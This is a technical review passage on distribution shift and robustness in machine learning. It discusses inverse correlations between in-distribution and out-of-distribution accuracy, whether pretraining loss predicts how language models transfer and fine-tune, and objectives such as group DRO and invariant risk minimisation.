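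They returned to Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no clear trend. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze all the layers except the last, and retrained that layer by empirical risk minimization. They retrained each network with every combination of ten new seeds and 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every one of the ten original networks, training for more epochs raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The ID accuracies covered a narrow range, so the pattern was faint and sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot.

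To cover a wider range, they also trained sets of 24 linear classifiers on the same frozen features, adding a penalty when two classifiers responded to the same changes in the features. The resulting models showed a much clearer pattern, in which OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

Teney and colleagues then replotted their ERM models, keeping only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten original networks on one graph. The models formed a nearly vertical strip, and the downward slopes disappeared. Large differences in OOD accuracy between the original networks hid the trend within each one. Keeping only models trained for the same time also removed most of the variation that produced the trend.

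Choosing models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. The Spawrious benchmark paper found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but it had tuned every method for ID accuracy, so nearly all of them scored 98% or 99% on it. Teney and colleagues object that this procedure could not have found a trade-off even if there was one. When the two accuracies conflict, discarding models with lower ID accuracy also discards the most robust ones.

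They found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy served as the OOD measure. In another, models sorted the abstracts of research papers into 172 categories, and the training and test papers came from different periods. These experiments used standard training without the penalty on similar classifiers, so they are better evidence about ordinary practice than the clearest plots from Camelyon17.

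The results show that inverse correlations occur outside invented examples, but not how common they are, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. They informally suggest that under mild shifts, OOD accuracy tends to rise with ID accuracy, while under larger shifts it tends to fall, and under the most severe shifts it is poor for every model. On Camelyon17, methods that used additional knowledge about the images had already exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the experiment, so the trade-off was not a limit of the task.

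### Label noise

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the downward slope to networks that fit incorrect labels by using features irrelevant to the task, which the paper calls *nuisance features*.

They tested this on satellite images in which the type of building or site was spuriously correlated with the region of the world. For some models, they also corrupted the training labels with a noise probability of 0.5. In total, they trained more than 400 models, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

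| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

When the labels were clean, the spurious correlation did not make the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data negative. On handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, the relation was likewise positive with little label noise and negative with a lot. Further experiments indicated that the negative relation required the spurious correlation as well as label noise.

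The models in the second row differed in ID accuracy, but all had zero training error, so training error could not have ranked them. Comparing the last two rows is more informative about optimisation pressure, because it shows that when the labels are noisy, pushing the training error to zero changes which kind of model does well on Q.

If a clear photograph of an airport is labelled "stadium", the model cannot fit the label using the features that identify airports. It has to use something peculiar to that image, such as a pattern of shadows. Fitting each such example puts weight on more nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on P, where the features take their usual values, but they can do more when a shift changes many of those values at once.

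Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier gives non-zero weight to K nuisance features, with absolute weights between τ and M. A shift adds an independent random amount to each of them. On average, this lowers the classifier's score by at least γ times the sum of the absolute weights, and σ measures how much each amount varies. If C is the highest score that any correctly classified positive example had before the shift, and C is at most τγK, then the shift makes each such example wrong with probability at least

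1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = K(τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²).

The average fall in the score grows in proportion to K, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √K. With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the formula gives an error rate of at least 34% for 30 nuisance features and more than 99.9% for 100.

More training data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy when some labels are wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong, 10,000 examples contain about 100 errors and a million contain about 10,000, and a model that fits the training data perfectly must fit all of them. In a linear simulation, larger datasets always raised in-distribution accuracy, but they lowered out-of-distribution accuracy when the labels were noisy.

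The theorem assumes that the shift opposes the learned weights, whereas the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues assumes that the shift is unrelated to them. This difference largely explains why the theorem predicts a failure and the model predicts a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Sanyal and colleagues reply that a shift only slightly opposed to the weights is enough to cause the failure when there are many nuisance features, and that a shift that helps one class may harm the other. Both points are reasonable, but whether real shifts oppose the weights has to be tested empirically.

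### OODSelect

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also do worse on some groups of new examples, even when they are more accurate on the new test set as a whole. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding such groups.

The method starts with a table that records which models classify which OOD examples correctly. Let Z_ij be 1 if model i is right about example j and 0 otherwise. Each example receives a weight s_j between 0 and 1, so model i's accuracy on the weighted examples is

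(Z_i1 s₁ + … + Z_id s_d) / (s₁ + … + s_d).

To find about S examples, gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

r + λ(S − (s₁ + … + s_d))²,

where r is the correlation across models between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy, both on the probit scale. The correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line and −1 for a perfect falling one. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The search does not use any information about what the images contain.

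Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four datasets, and the 71,433 OOD images came from a fifth, collected at a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all the OOD images, but −0.60 on 55,000 of them (77%) chosen by OODSelect. The appendix gives −0.46 for the same number of images, with a standard error of 0.14. Both values are negative, but the exact correlation is uncertain.

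| Chest images selected | OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Other datasets had smaller subsets of this kind. Salaudeen and colleagues looked in each one for the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. These subsets contained roughly half of the examples in a dataset of online comments and a quarter of the wildlife photographs from a new camera, but only 6% of the sketches in a dataset of everyday objects.

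One objection is that the examples were chosen to make the correlation negative. Choosing examples can reverse a ranking even if the subset keeps most of the data. Suppose one model is right on 90% of examples and another on 80%, and their errors are independent. If we remove the 18% of examples that only the better model gets right, the worse model scores 97.6% on the remaining 82%, and the better one scores 87.8%.

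If that were the whole explanation, the reversal would disappear with new models, whose chance errors would fall on different examples. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation. The reversal persisted in these held-out models. It also persisted, though with a different strength, when the models used for selection and testing had different architectures, such as ResNets and vision transformers. This is good evidence that different models share the pattern.

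Results on held-out models cannot show why those models share the reversal. Wrong labels are one possible reason, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. To test whether the selected examples were just difficult or mislabelled, Salaudeen and colleagues looked at the examples that models misclassified most often. They report that the correlation on these was near zero, but in their detailed results it reached −0.44 for 7,500 chest images and −0.51 for 500 tissue images from one hospital. Difficulty or wrong labels could therefore account for part of the reversal.

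The size of a subset can also be a misleading guide to how much accuracy is lost, because correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Suppose that every model is right on 50,000 of the 55,000 images, and that accuracy on the other 5,000 falls from 60% to 40% as ID accuracy rises. Accuracy on the whole subset then falls only from 96.4% to 94.5%, but the correlation can still be close to −1. A large subset with a negative correlation may therefore consist mostly of examples on which the models hardly differ.

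Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the subsets are meaningful groups. In the chest X-rays, a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the selected images than in the full set (68% against 61%), while the share of images without any abnormality hardly changed. The selected images also differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. These differences are statistically significant, but the increase in lung-lining conditions does not show which feature led to the models' errors. In other datasets, automatically generated descriptions of the selected images were not reliable enough to identify such a feature.

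Vision-language models tested zero-shot did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not count this as evidence of robustness, because these models had not been trained on the usual ID data or might have seen both the ID and OOD data during pretraining. In either case, the comparison is not between familiar and unfamiliar data.

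Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy is still a good rule for a new hospital whose patients resemble those in the full set of chest X-rays. If the set 𝒬 also includes hospitals whose patients resemble those in the selected subset, following this rule can lead to a worse model. A hospital cannot use OODSelect to find out in advance which case applies, because the search needs labelled images from Q.

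## Pretraining loss in language models

Studies of accuracy on the line require researchers to know which test data come from a model's training distribution and which do not. This is harder to determine for a large language model, whose training text can include much of the public web. Developers still choose many training settings by pretraining loss alone, so it matters what that loss predicts.

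### Next-token loss and what it might predict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text x₁, …, x_T is the average cross-entropy,

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | all earlier tokens)].

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, L is ln 10, or about 2.30. Many researchers report the perplexity, e^L, which is 10 in this case.

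*Pretraining* lowers this loss on a large, general collection of text and produces a *base model*. Developers then usually *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. In *instruction tuning*, for example, the dataset contains requests and suitable responses. Researchers usually measure "pretraining loss" on held-out text from the pretraining collection, so it is strictly an ID loss rather than a training loss.

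It is less clear what counts as out-of-distribution. A web collection contains some law, chemistry and Finnish, so legal documents may be rarer in the collection than at deployment, but they are not a new kind of text. Studies also use the term differently. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) treats C4, a collection of web pages, as out-of-distribution for models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) pretrains small models on C4 itself but still counts C4 as out-of-distribution, because it reserves "in-distribution" for the later fine-tuning task. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that it has no matched pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, and compares all its text collections with all its tasks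 instead.

Pretraining loss could predict a model's loss on other text, its accuracy on tasks, or its performance after further training. The first two concern distribution shift, because the data change but the model doesn't. The third concerns *adaptability*, because fine-tuning changes the model. A base model could perform well on unfamiliar text and still be hard to fine-tune.

### Loss-to-loss relations

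Mayilvahanan and colleagues make the strongest case for pretraining loss as a proxy. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For two datasets x and y, they found that the losses of models pretrained on the same text follow a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

E_x and E_y are estimates of the lowest losses that models pretrained on that text could reach, and K and κ are positive numbers fitted to the checkpoints. If E_x = 2, E_y = 3, K = 1.5 and κ = 1, lowering L_x from 3 to 2.5 lowers L_y from 4.5 to 3.75. The curve always rises, so of two models on the same curve, the one with the lower loss on x also has the lower loss on y, which is evidence against the ranking claim.

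For tasks, they measured the model's loss on the correct answer given the question. They then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the optimiser settings made almost no difference, and changing how it split text into tokens made little. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention, hardly moved the curve, but changing the pretraining text moved it a great deal.

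The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. The Pile is a mixed collection of English text, and the version used here excludes copyrighted material.

| Pretraining text | Architecture | Loss on held-out text of the same kind | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
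| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

For a fixed dataset, pretraining loss is a good guide to task loss, but it can mislead when models are trained on different datasets. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on their own kind of text and the lowest average loss on the five collections, but their task loss was much higher than that of the FineWeb-Edu models. Each dataset has its own curve, with its own K, κ, E_x and E_y, so comparing losses between datasets does not show which model will do better on y. Some kinds of text are also easier to predict than others, whatever the model has learned.

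No dataset gave the lowest loss on every benchmark. More than half of the difference between the FineWeb-Edu and Pile models came from the exam questions in MMLU, where the Mamba models had losses of 2.14 and 4.51, respectively. The C4 models had the lowest loss on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects.

The effect of architecture was small but perhaps not zero. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama had a slightly lower average loss than Mamba on text but a higher one on tasks, and the same was true of a pair of smaller models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only common settings, including two values of weight decay, 0.033 and 0.1. They mention that one unusual method, gradually increasing a model's depth during training, did change the relation between loss and accuracy.

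### Distillation and unfamiliar text

A change to the training objective can also break the link between loss on familiar text and loss on other text. In *distillation*, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token, as well as from the token that actually came next. Lu and Liu trained students to minimise

(1 − α) × next-token loss + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities,

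where α lies between 0 and 1 and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. They compared each student with an ordinary model of the same size that saw the same text in the same order. Their OOD test used 11 other collections, including legal judgments, computer code, mathematics and text in several languages.

The table shows results for students with 8 billion parameters. Students and teachers each trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and the percentages are changes relative to the ordinary model.

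| Teacher's parameters | Perplexity on held-out FineWeb-Edu | Perplexity on the 11 other collections | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 3.2% worse | 1.4% better | 0.3% worse |
| 1.7 billion | 1.9% worse | 3.4% better | 0.6% better |
| 3.8 billion | 0.6% worse | 4.8% better | 1.8% better |
| 8 billion | 0.8% better | 7.1% better | 3.1% better |

With each of the three smaller teachers, the student did worse than the ordinary model on familiar text but better on the other collections. This is direct evidence for the ranking claim in language models, though it concerns distribution shift rather than adaptability.

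Lu and Liu chose the best of six values of α separately for each column. With the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher, the best value was 0.2 for familiar text and 0.4 for the other collections, so the two figures come from different students. The reversal still holds, because even the best student on familiar text did worse than the ordinary model, so the student with α = 0.4 must have done worse too. However, choosing α by the test results makes the gains look slightly larger than they are, which matters most for the 1.4% gain.

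A student model can improve by learning from a teacher that is no better than it is. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher with the same size and amount of training but a different random seed, its perplexity improved by 1.0% on familiar text and 3.5% on the other collections. Zhang and Bottou similarly found that joining image networks with different seeds helped more on new tasks than on the original one. The teacher may also have seen pages that the student had not, although this should have helped on familiar text too.

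The teacher's loss predicted well how much a student would improve on familiar text, but not on other text. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 6.8 and one with 1.7 billion had a perplexity of 10.2. A 1.7-billion-parameter student improved slightly more on other text with the weaker teacher than with the stronger one (7.6% against 7.2%), and its benchmark accuracy also rose more (4.3% against 2.8%).

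### Accuracy across seeds and checkpoints

Task accuracy is harder to predict than task loss. If a model raises the probability of a correct answer from 5% to 15%, its loss on that answer falls from 3.00 to 1.90, but it still answers wrongly if it gives another option a 30% probability. In one experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, Mamba's loss on a set of hard science questions followed the usual curve, although its accuracy never rose above chance.

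Models with similar accuracy may also give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their initial weights and in how the training text was shuffled and grouped. Accuracy was mostly stable across runs, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For four-option questions with 25% chance agreement, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

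Only two runs had clearly unusual accuracy, both with 410 million parameters. They were also the only two whose loss had jumped suddenly during training, so watching the loss would have revealed that something was wrong.

Downstream scores also fluctuate within a single training run. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with up to 13 billion parameters. Scores generally improved during training, but in eight of nine task categories they kept rising and falling between neighbouring checkpoints. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, its multiple-choice score averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Its average over all categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

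Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints reduced these fluctuations and often raised the scores slightly. If the checkpoints are close enough, the averaged model's score is about the average of their scores, so random rises and falls partly cancel. Without such averaging, a gap of two or three points on one benchmark is weak evidence that one checkpoint is better than another.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

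*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, a 2022 paper by Hong Liu and colleagues, argues that language models with equal pretraining loss can transfer unequally to other tasks, depending on the implicit bias of their training. This is another example of underspecification, with the models compared by their performance after further training. According to Springer and colleagues, Liu's team studied pretraining that continued after the loss had converged and suggested that the extra training improved transfer.

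Springer and colleagues found that extra pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, and in their experiments this happened while the base model was still improving. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on an instruction-tuning dataset, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They call this effect *catastrophic overtraining*.

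Each result is an average over three fine-tuning runs, but all the checkpoints come from one pretraining run. The error bars therefore don't include the fluctuations between checkpoints that Nishida and colleagues measured. Chance is still less likely to explain the decline than it would be for a single benchmark, because performance fell on several benchmarks and with two instruction datasets. When the team instead fine-tuned the checkpoints to handle images, performance on image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining, while performance on some text benchmarks declined.

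The proposed cause is *progressive sensitivity*, which means that the same change to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, and perplexity on C4 rose more in models with more pretraining. At first, longer pretraining still lowered the perplexity after noise, because the base model improved faster than the damage grew. Eventually the damage grew faster, and the perplexity after noise began to rise. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

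They also derived this pattern for a linear network with two layers, which learns the strongest features of its data first. Suppose there are d inputs and the next feature has strength σ. Learning it lowers the pretraining loss by σ². Now add independent noise of variance γ² to every weight. The noise in one layer passes through the weights of the other, and learning the feature makes those weights larger, so the expected damage grows by 2dγ²σ. The net effect of learning the feature on the loss after noise is

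σ × (2dγ² − σ).

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss after noise by 3. Learning a feature of strength 0.25 lowers the loss before noise by 0.0625 but raises the loss after noise by the same amount. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker features, so it eventually raises the loss after noise.

In this model, fine-tuning changes the strength of each learned feature from σ to a new value σ′, which adds (σ′ − σ)² to the pretraining loss. Features the network never learned stay at zero, and each adds σ². Learning a feature during pretraining therefore raises the pretraining loss after fine-tuning if σ′ is more than twice σ. A penalty that keeps fine-tuning close to the original weights can delay this harm, but the network then learns the new task less well.

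This resembles the component claim, since features that lower the base model's loss raise the loss once the weights have been altered. But both measurements use the same pretraining data, whereas the component claim is about what happens when the data changes and the weights don't.

### The learning rate and the size of the model

Learning rate confounds the comparison of OLMo-1B checkpoints. The model's developers lowered it during pretraining, so checkpoints trained on more tokens also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then fine-tuned the models on datasets for mathematics, code, question answering and classification.

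Longer pretraining still made the models more sensitive, but the harm depended on the task. In the main results, for models with 30 million parameters and the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, very long pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on C4 for four of six datasets and on the fine-tuning task itself for two. The harm doesn't appear if the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls fast enough as pretraining gets longer, because the smaller changes to the weights then make up for the greater sensitivity.

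Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, accept the effect as real and attribute it partly to the learning rate. They report that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes the model *sharper*, meaning its loss rises more steeply when its weights change, and that this makes it forget more during fine-tuning. The controlled runs do not rule this out, because they all ended at the same learning rate but also all lowered it during training. Rofin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with large steps and with small steps produces qualitatively different models, even when both reach the same fine-tuning loss.

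Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still be susceptible, because these were trained on at most about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B showed the effect from about 2,500. If the effect depended only on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to show it, more than the 15 trillion used for Llama 3 8B. That extrapolation is unreliable, since the effect may not depend on the ratio.

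The harm may also be avoidable. Springer and colleagues mention *data replay*, which mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, as a possible remedy. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay significantly reduced forgetting, measured by the loss on C4. This supports replay in general, but a direct test would have to compare models with different amounts of pretraining.

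### Weight decay and plasticity

The choice of weight decay, like the amount of pretraining, can improve the base model and make it harder to adapt. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different weight decays, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. *Plasticity* is their term for how well a model learns from further training. The table gives the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss and the one with the best average results after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

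| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the clearest conflict. The pretraining loss was 2.6088 with the usual default weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. The highest of these losses means a perplexity about 10% above the default's. Both models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

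Models with lower pretraining loss still tended to perform better after fine-tuning, though the loss did not fully determine the results. No group had more than ten models, and the two best settings were the same for the largest model. Han and colleagues accept that for very large or heavily trained models, the benefits of a much lower loss may outweigh those of plasticity. Their results do not contradict the loss-to-loss relations, which concern models without fine-tuning and a much narrower range of weight decay.

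These results are harder to reconcile with Zhang and Bottou's image networks, where slight weight decay made the features less useful for another task. In the language models, linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles were generally more accurate after pretraining with stronger weight decay. Weight decay also lowered the rank of the attention matrices, so lower rank can accompany either better or worse transfer. The results may differ because the language models learned from a large and varied collection of text, so the features that weight decay removed may have mattered less for other tasks.

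### Chemical language models

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) measured shift and adaptability in the same chemical language models, which read molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds. These models learned to fill in masked symbols rather than predict the next one, so their loss differs slightly from that of an ordinary language model. Sagawa and Kojima tested them on 36 tasks of predicting a property of a molecule, such as its activity against HIV.

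They trained a model with 4.87 million parameters for four passes over 42.4 billion tokens, saving 17 checkpoints. The pretraining loss fell throughout, and so did the loss on the unfamiliar molecules from the 36 tasks. But performance after fine-tuning and the accuracy of linear probes both peaked before the end of the first pass. After that, fine-tuning performance stopped improving and probe accuracy tended to decline. On 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss tended to give worse linear probes.

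The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so learning rate decay cannot have caused this decline. Repeating the data cannot have started it either, because the peak came during the first pass over the data. Sagawa and Kojima suggest that the model became too specialised in the pretraining task.

Increasing model size had a different effect from training longer. Larger models, with up to 204 million parameters, had lower pretraining loss and usually did better both after fine-tuning and with linear probes. Whether a lower loss predicts better transfer therefore depends partly on how the developer lowered it.

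Liu and colleagues proposed that the curvature of the loss, measured by the trace of its Hessian matrix, predicts transfer better than the loss itself. In the chemical models, the trace fell along with the pretraining loss and did not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning. A second measure, which compares the gradients of the pretraining and target tasks, was also unreliable. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidate checkpoints on a small validation set from the target task, which is possible only when the developer knows the task in advance and has labelled data for it.

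## Training objectives designed for robustness

Average loss may be a poor proxy for robustness but still the best one available. To improve on it, an objective has to use information that the average leaves out, such as each training example's group or source. It also has to produce better models in practice, which is harder than devising a sensible formula.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

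Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Kirichenko and colleagues roughly matched by refitting a network's last layer, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Suppose that the training data fall into known groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, and let R_g(f) be the average loss on group g. The objective is to find the model f that minimises

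max over g of R_g(f).

This is the worst-case risk R_OOD when the set 𝒬 contains every mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group.

Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model can make predictions without one. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced gives each group a weight. At every step, it increases the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network, weighting each example by its group's weight.

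The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples. "Standard" means the usual regularisation, with training until the network fits nearly all the training data.

| Dataset and training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity hair colour, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
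| Celebrity hair colour, strong penalty on weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Celebrity hair colour, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO makes little difference under standard training because the network can drive the loss on every training example close to zero. The average loss and the worst group's loss are then both close to zero, so a network trained by ERM is already nearly optimal for group DRO. If the network has memorised the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, both objectives can be close to zero even if it fails on new images of the same kind.

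A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples it leaves unfitted. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM fitted 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while group DRO fitted 97.5%.

Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement under standard training, but in their results it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points. Two training procedures can have the same minimum and still produce different networks. Perhaps group DRO helped by giving the rare groups more influence early in training, while their loss was still high.

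Regularisation does not remove the generalisation gap completely. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

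A simpler way to use group labels is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, this gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. Most of the gain therefore came from using the group labels rather than from minimising the worst-group loss. On MNLI, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

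Group DRO protects only against new mixtures of the groups in training. In the linear example with X₁ and X₂, suppose the variance of X₁ and of the noise E is 10 in one data source and 20 in another. No linear predictor has a lower error on the noisier source than on the other, so group DRO minimises the error on the noisier one. It gives X₂ a weight of 20/21, while ERM on equal amounts of data from both sources gives it 15/16. Group DRO relies slightly more on the unreliable input because X₂ is useful in both sources and the objective does not penalise differences between the sources in how X₂ relates to Y.

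### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to use that difference. They call each source an environment and split the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise the total loss

R₁(w ∘ Φ) + R₂(w ∘ Φ) + …

over the training environments, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them. The problem is *bilevel* because each condition contains a minimisation of its own. For squared error and cross-entropy, the condition means that a given value of the features implies the same average label in every environment where that value occurs.

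IRM requires an environment label for each training example, and the spurious relations must differ between environments. Splitting one dataset at random would not help, because the parts would all have the same distribution. Researchers commonly shuffle data from several sources together, which destroys the information that IRM needs.

The bilevel problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version called IRMv1. It lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies that prediction by a number w, and checks whether w = 1 is the best multiplier in each environment. The quantity to minimise is the sum over environments of

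R_e(Φ) + λ × (derivative of R_e(wΦ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the linear example, ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. The derivative is about 0.59 in the first source and −0.59 in the second, so slightly smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The derivatives cancel in the average loss, but the penalty uses their squares, which do not cancel. Using X₁ alone makes both derivatives zero. The only other linear predictor with no penalty is the constant zero, which the loss term rules out.

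To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so no classifier that uses only shape can exceed 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
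|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This is a clear case of the ranking claim, though on a dataset built to produce one, and it shows that a different objective can help a lot when the environments reveal which feature is unstable. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the comparison favoured IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the one that did best in an evaluation that included the test environment, but they chose ERM's settings arbitrarily.

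### Unstable features that pass the test

IRM can fail when an unstable feature looks stable in the training environments. In the Gaussian model that Rosenfeld and colleagues studied, each environment has its own means for the environmental features. Suppose two such features have means y and 3y in one training environment and 3y and y in another, with independent noise of variance 1. Neither feature is stable alone, but their sum has mean 4y and variance 2 in both environments. The best way to use the sum is therefore the same in both, which satisfies IRM's condition. Because using the sum also lowers the loss, IRM relies on it. If the means at deployment are −y and −3y, the sum points to the wrong label.

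A third training environment in which both means are y would expose the problem, because the sum would then have mean 2y. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear models and apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. They also prove that, with the same number or fewer, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. Photographs presumably have far more environmental features than any dataset has training environments.

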